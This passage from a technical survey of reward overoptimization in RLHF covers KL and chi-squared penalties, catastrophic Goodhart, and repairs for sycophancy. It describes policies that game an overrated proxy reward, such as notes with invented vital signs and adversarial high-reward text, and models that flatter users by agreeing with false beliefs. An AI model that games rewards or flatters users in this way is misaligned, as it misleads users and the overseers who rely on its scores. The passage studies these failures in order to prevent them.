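With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, for instance, moving more than 8.7 nats from the reference model would not raise this limit. The theory explains why the true reward has a limit, but not why it can fall. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimizing this proxy cannot lower the true reward on average. For the true reward to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train policies, so whether the same rule holds for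 reinforcement learning remains to be tested.

### The price of a rare exploit

One kind of overrated output is enough to make the true reward rise and then fall, even under an exact tilt. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a thousand outputs. A policy that produces only the exploit has a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the divergence would only double.

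Suppose for now that all outputs except the exploit have the same proxy reward, and that the exploit's reward is higher by A. The tilt then multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(λA).

| λ × advantage | Exploit's share of outputs | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 29% | 1.39 |
| 8 | 75% | 4.61 |
| 10 | 96% | 6.43 |

The exploit's probability rises from low to high within a narrow range of λ. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1 raises it to 96%. A developer would probably not anticipate this, because a sample of 100 outputs from the reference model has a 90% chance of containing no exploits.

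Suppose now that the ordinary outputs vary in quality. Their proxy reward equals their true reward and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exploit has a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −2.

| λ | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | Exploit's share | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
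| 0.75 | 0.47 | 6.4% | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 20% | 1.98 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 4.73 | 72% | 4.76 | −1.04 |
| 2 | 6.52 | 96% | 5.83 | −1.83 |

The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about half a nat, then falls below its starting level. Every row is an exact projection, so better optimization would not help. The proxy also looks excellent before optimization, since its correlation with the true reward is 0.97 among the reference model's outputs. A penalty strong enough to stop the policy near half a nat would work well here, but a developer who can see only the proxy reward cannot tell where to stop.

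### When errors are independent of quality

Some errors in the proxy reward are harmless under the tilt. If the proxy reward is the true reward v plus an error x, the tilt's weight is exp(λv) × exp(λx). If x is also independent of v among the reference model's outputs, the factor for x cancels from the distribution of v. The true reward then has the same distribution as if training had used it directly with the same λ.

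Such errors still reduce the true reward gained at a given KL divergence. If v and x are normal with equal variances, the policy gains only 71% as much as it would with a perfect proxy. But the true reward never falls as λ grows. Gao and colleagues used a similar argument to conclude that independent noise alone could not explain their curves.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a theorem for the favourable case. If the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), and the true reward has no upper limit, then the ideal policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. The factoring argument also needs Z_λ to be finite. It is finite at every λ for normal errors, but only up to a certain λ for errors with exponential tails.

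Independence matters even when the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting outputs with ever higher proxy scores drives the average true reward back to zero, because the most extreme scores come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. An exact tilt does a little better, but its average true reward stays below 1 however large λ becomes.

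### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches its average under the reference model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

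The construction gives a small share of the policy's probability to outputs with proxy rewards above a high threshold, without changing their relative probabilities. For example, suppose a reference output scores above x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, so the average score is 1.5.

| Threshold | Share of outputs above the threshold | Gain in average proxy reward | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
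| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

With each tenfold increase in the threshold, the policy can produce extreme outputs a tenth as often for the same gain. These outputs also become rarer under the reference model, but the KL divergence grows only logarithmically with that rarity, so the total divergence falls.

For a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z_λ is infinite at every positive λ, so the tilted distribution does not exist. The objective's supremum is β log Z_λ, so the objective is unbounded above at any penalty strength. Every reward slice above the reference model's average contains distributions arbitrarily close to the reference model, but no closest one.

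Training might not find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might still improve. They are more pessimistic about holding KL at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the proxy reward is very high, making the exploits more extreme and letting ordinary answers get worse would yield more proxy reward than using the exploits less often.

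A bounded reward rules out the infinite case, but clipping rewards to bound them can misstate the goal, for example by understating rare, huge losses in a trading system. The theorem also cannot apply literally to a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, because it has finitely many possible outputs and so their rewards are bounded. The practical concern is whether very improbable outputs have high enough rewards to offset their rarity. This happens for an output with log probability −L when λ times its reward advantage over an average answer exceeds L.

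Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. On sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also close to normally distributed, but it was unclear whether the larger model's were. They then searched for high-scoring sequences with an optimizer designed for adversarial attacks. The best sequence they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

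These tests suggest that the reward models' errors were light-tailed, but a search cannot cover all possible sequences. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack, TOMPA, that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards. They agree that common reward models usually seem light-tailed on ordinary text.

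If so, heavy tails probably do not explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that the proxy's errors depend on quality, since outputs that it overrates may have features that make them worse. The rare-exploit example has light-tailed rewards, so it shows that such dependence is sufficient even without heavy tails.

### Chi-squared penalties

The KL price of an exploit is low because it grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster:

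χ²(π‖π_ref) = average of [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]² over the reference model's outputs

For a policy that produces only the one-in-a-thousand exploit, the chi-squared divergence is 999, while the KL divergence is 6.9. If all other outputs have equal rewards and the exploit's reward exceeds theirs by ten times β, a KL penalty gives the exploit a probability of 96%, while a chi-squared penalty with the same β gives it 0.6%. The two values of β are not directly comparable, but the exploit's reward advantage would have to be about 1,900 times β for it to reach 96% under the chi-squared penalty.

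With a chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × (r(y) − t), where t is a threshold, and outputs with rewards below t get no probability. Above t, the weight on an output rises linearly with its reward, instead of exponentially as it does with a KL penalty. If t is below every reward, the average true reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward itself under the reference model, so any positive correlation between the two ensures an improvement.

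Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan build on this correlation in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference model, and measure both gains in standard deviations. For any policy,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²(π‖π_ref)] / ρ

The formula follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can contribute at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ² to the proxy gain, so the rest must come from the true reward. In the example with normally distributed quality, a policy that always uses the exploit has a proxy gain of 5.9 standard deviations. Under the formula, its true reward can fall by at most 2.0, and it does fall by almost exactly that much. By contrast, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 must have a true gain of at least 0.67.

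Zhang and colleagues tested a related family of penalties, the Rényi divergences. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) had already used in preference training. Zhang's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, so at the eighth power a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

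With these rewards and a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, so the result shows that Rényi penalties can help with such rewards but doesn't show how often they occur. They also used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

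The logarithm in the order-2 penalty also weakens its protection. For a policy that produces only the exploit, log(1 + χ²) is 6.9, the same as the KL divergence. If all other outputs have equal rewards and the exploit's advantage is ten times β, the objective has two peaks, one where the exploit makes up 0.6% of outputs and a higher one where it makes up 100%. Gradient training from the reference model would probably not cross the dip between them. The penalty works in this example because training stops at the lower peak. With the plain chi-squared penalty, the objective has only the peak at 0.6%.

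All these penalties depend only on the probabilities that the two models assign, so they suppress a rare correct proof as strongly as an equally rare exploit with the same reward. Distinguishing between the two requires information about the true reward.

### A second projection against sycophancy

If a developer knows which behaviour the proxy overrates, a second projection can hold that behaviour at its original level. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive such a projection for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. An exact tilt increases agreement on a prompt if the average of exp(λr) is higher among the reference model's agreeing answers than among those that correct the user. For small λ, comparing average rewards is enough.

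They trace the problem to the preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when a majority prefers agreement. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so a light tilt would reduce agreement.

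Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

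Their repair starts from the tilted distribution and finds the nearest policy, in KL(π‖p_λ), that agrees with the user no more often than the reference model does. The result is another tilt:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λ [r(y) − c × agreement(y)])

where agreement(y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(λr) among the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers. Then c is log(m₁/m₀)/λ, or zero if that is negative.

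For example, suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time. Agreeing answers have a reward of 1, and correcting answers have a reward of 0.5. With λ = 4, the ordinary tilt raises agreement to 65%. Subtracting c = 0.5 from the reward of each agreeing answer returns agreement to 20%. By the identity for the training objective, the repaired policy has the highest KL-regularized score among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model.

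The repair cannot make the model less sycophantic than it was before training, except where the reward already favours corrections. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Calculating c for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one value for all prompts with a false belief, which controls agreement only on average. They did not test the repair in training. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling, but that result does not show how much of training's other benefits the minimal penalty would preserve.

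### Labelling outputs that a tilt could favour

Developers often do not know in advance what the proxy overrates. Experts can label some outputs to find out, but labeling ordinary reference outputs will miss most rare exploits. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) choose which outputs to label based on where training might concentrate probability.

They consider a developer who labels some outputs, uses the labels to correct the proxy, and then trains a policy that reaches the exact tilt for the corrected proxy. Its score on the KL-regularized objective, calculated with the true reward, falls short of the best possible score by at most

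(λ/2) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error

The variance is over the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled outputs. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any tilt that might result and its probability under that distribution. If the developer labels outputs drawn from the reference model, and the tilt raises an exploit's probability from one in a thousand to 96%, the coverage factor is at least 957.

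The envelope is the distribution with the smallest worst-case coverage factor. It gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any plausible tilt would give it. A tilt is plausible if its reward is close to the current proxy. In practice, the envelope resembles a policy trained on the uncorrected proxy, but with more weight on that policy's less likely outputs. A developer can sample from the envelope by training such a policy and rejecting some of its outputs.

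Sampling from the envelope can require far fewer labels than sampling from the reference model. If K different bad outputs share a total reference probability of ε, finding them all takes on the order of K log K labels with the envelope and (K/ε) log K with the reference model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a Qwen model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong one that the user believed, and the proxy was a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. They calculated the tilt exactly with λ = 4, and without any labels it raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled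 notes, and the researchers then trained the policy with DPO.

| Source of labelled outputs | Trivia errors after 256 labels | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Reference model | above 33% | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In the trivia experiment, labelling every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference model. The experiment cleanly tests where to look for errors, because the tilt and the labels were exact. The clinical experiment is closer to practice, but its quality scores came from a language model instead of physicians.

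The guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the proxy, which developers usually cannot verify. A simpler alternative is to label outputs from a policy trained on the uncorrected proxy, much as developers do when they collect new human feedback between rounds of RLHF. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the envelope's extra weight on unlikely outputs was needed when the proxy overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts. In the clinical experiment, the envelope labels prevented the fall in quality, but the trained model's notes were barely better than the untrained model's.
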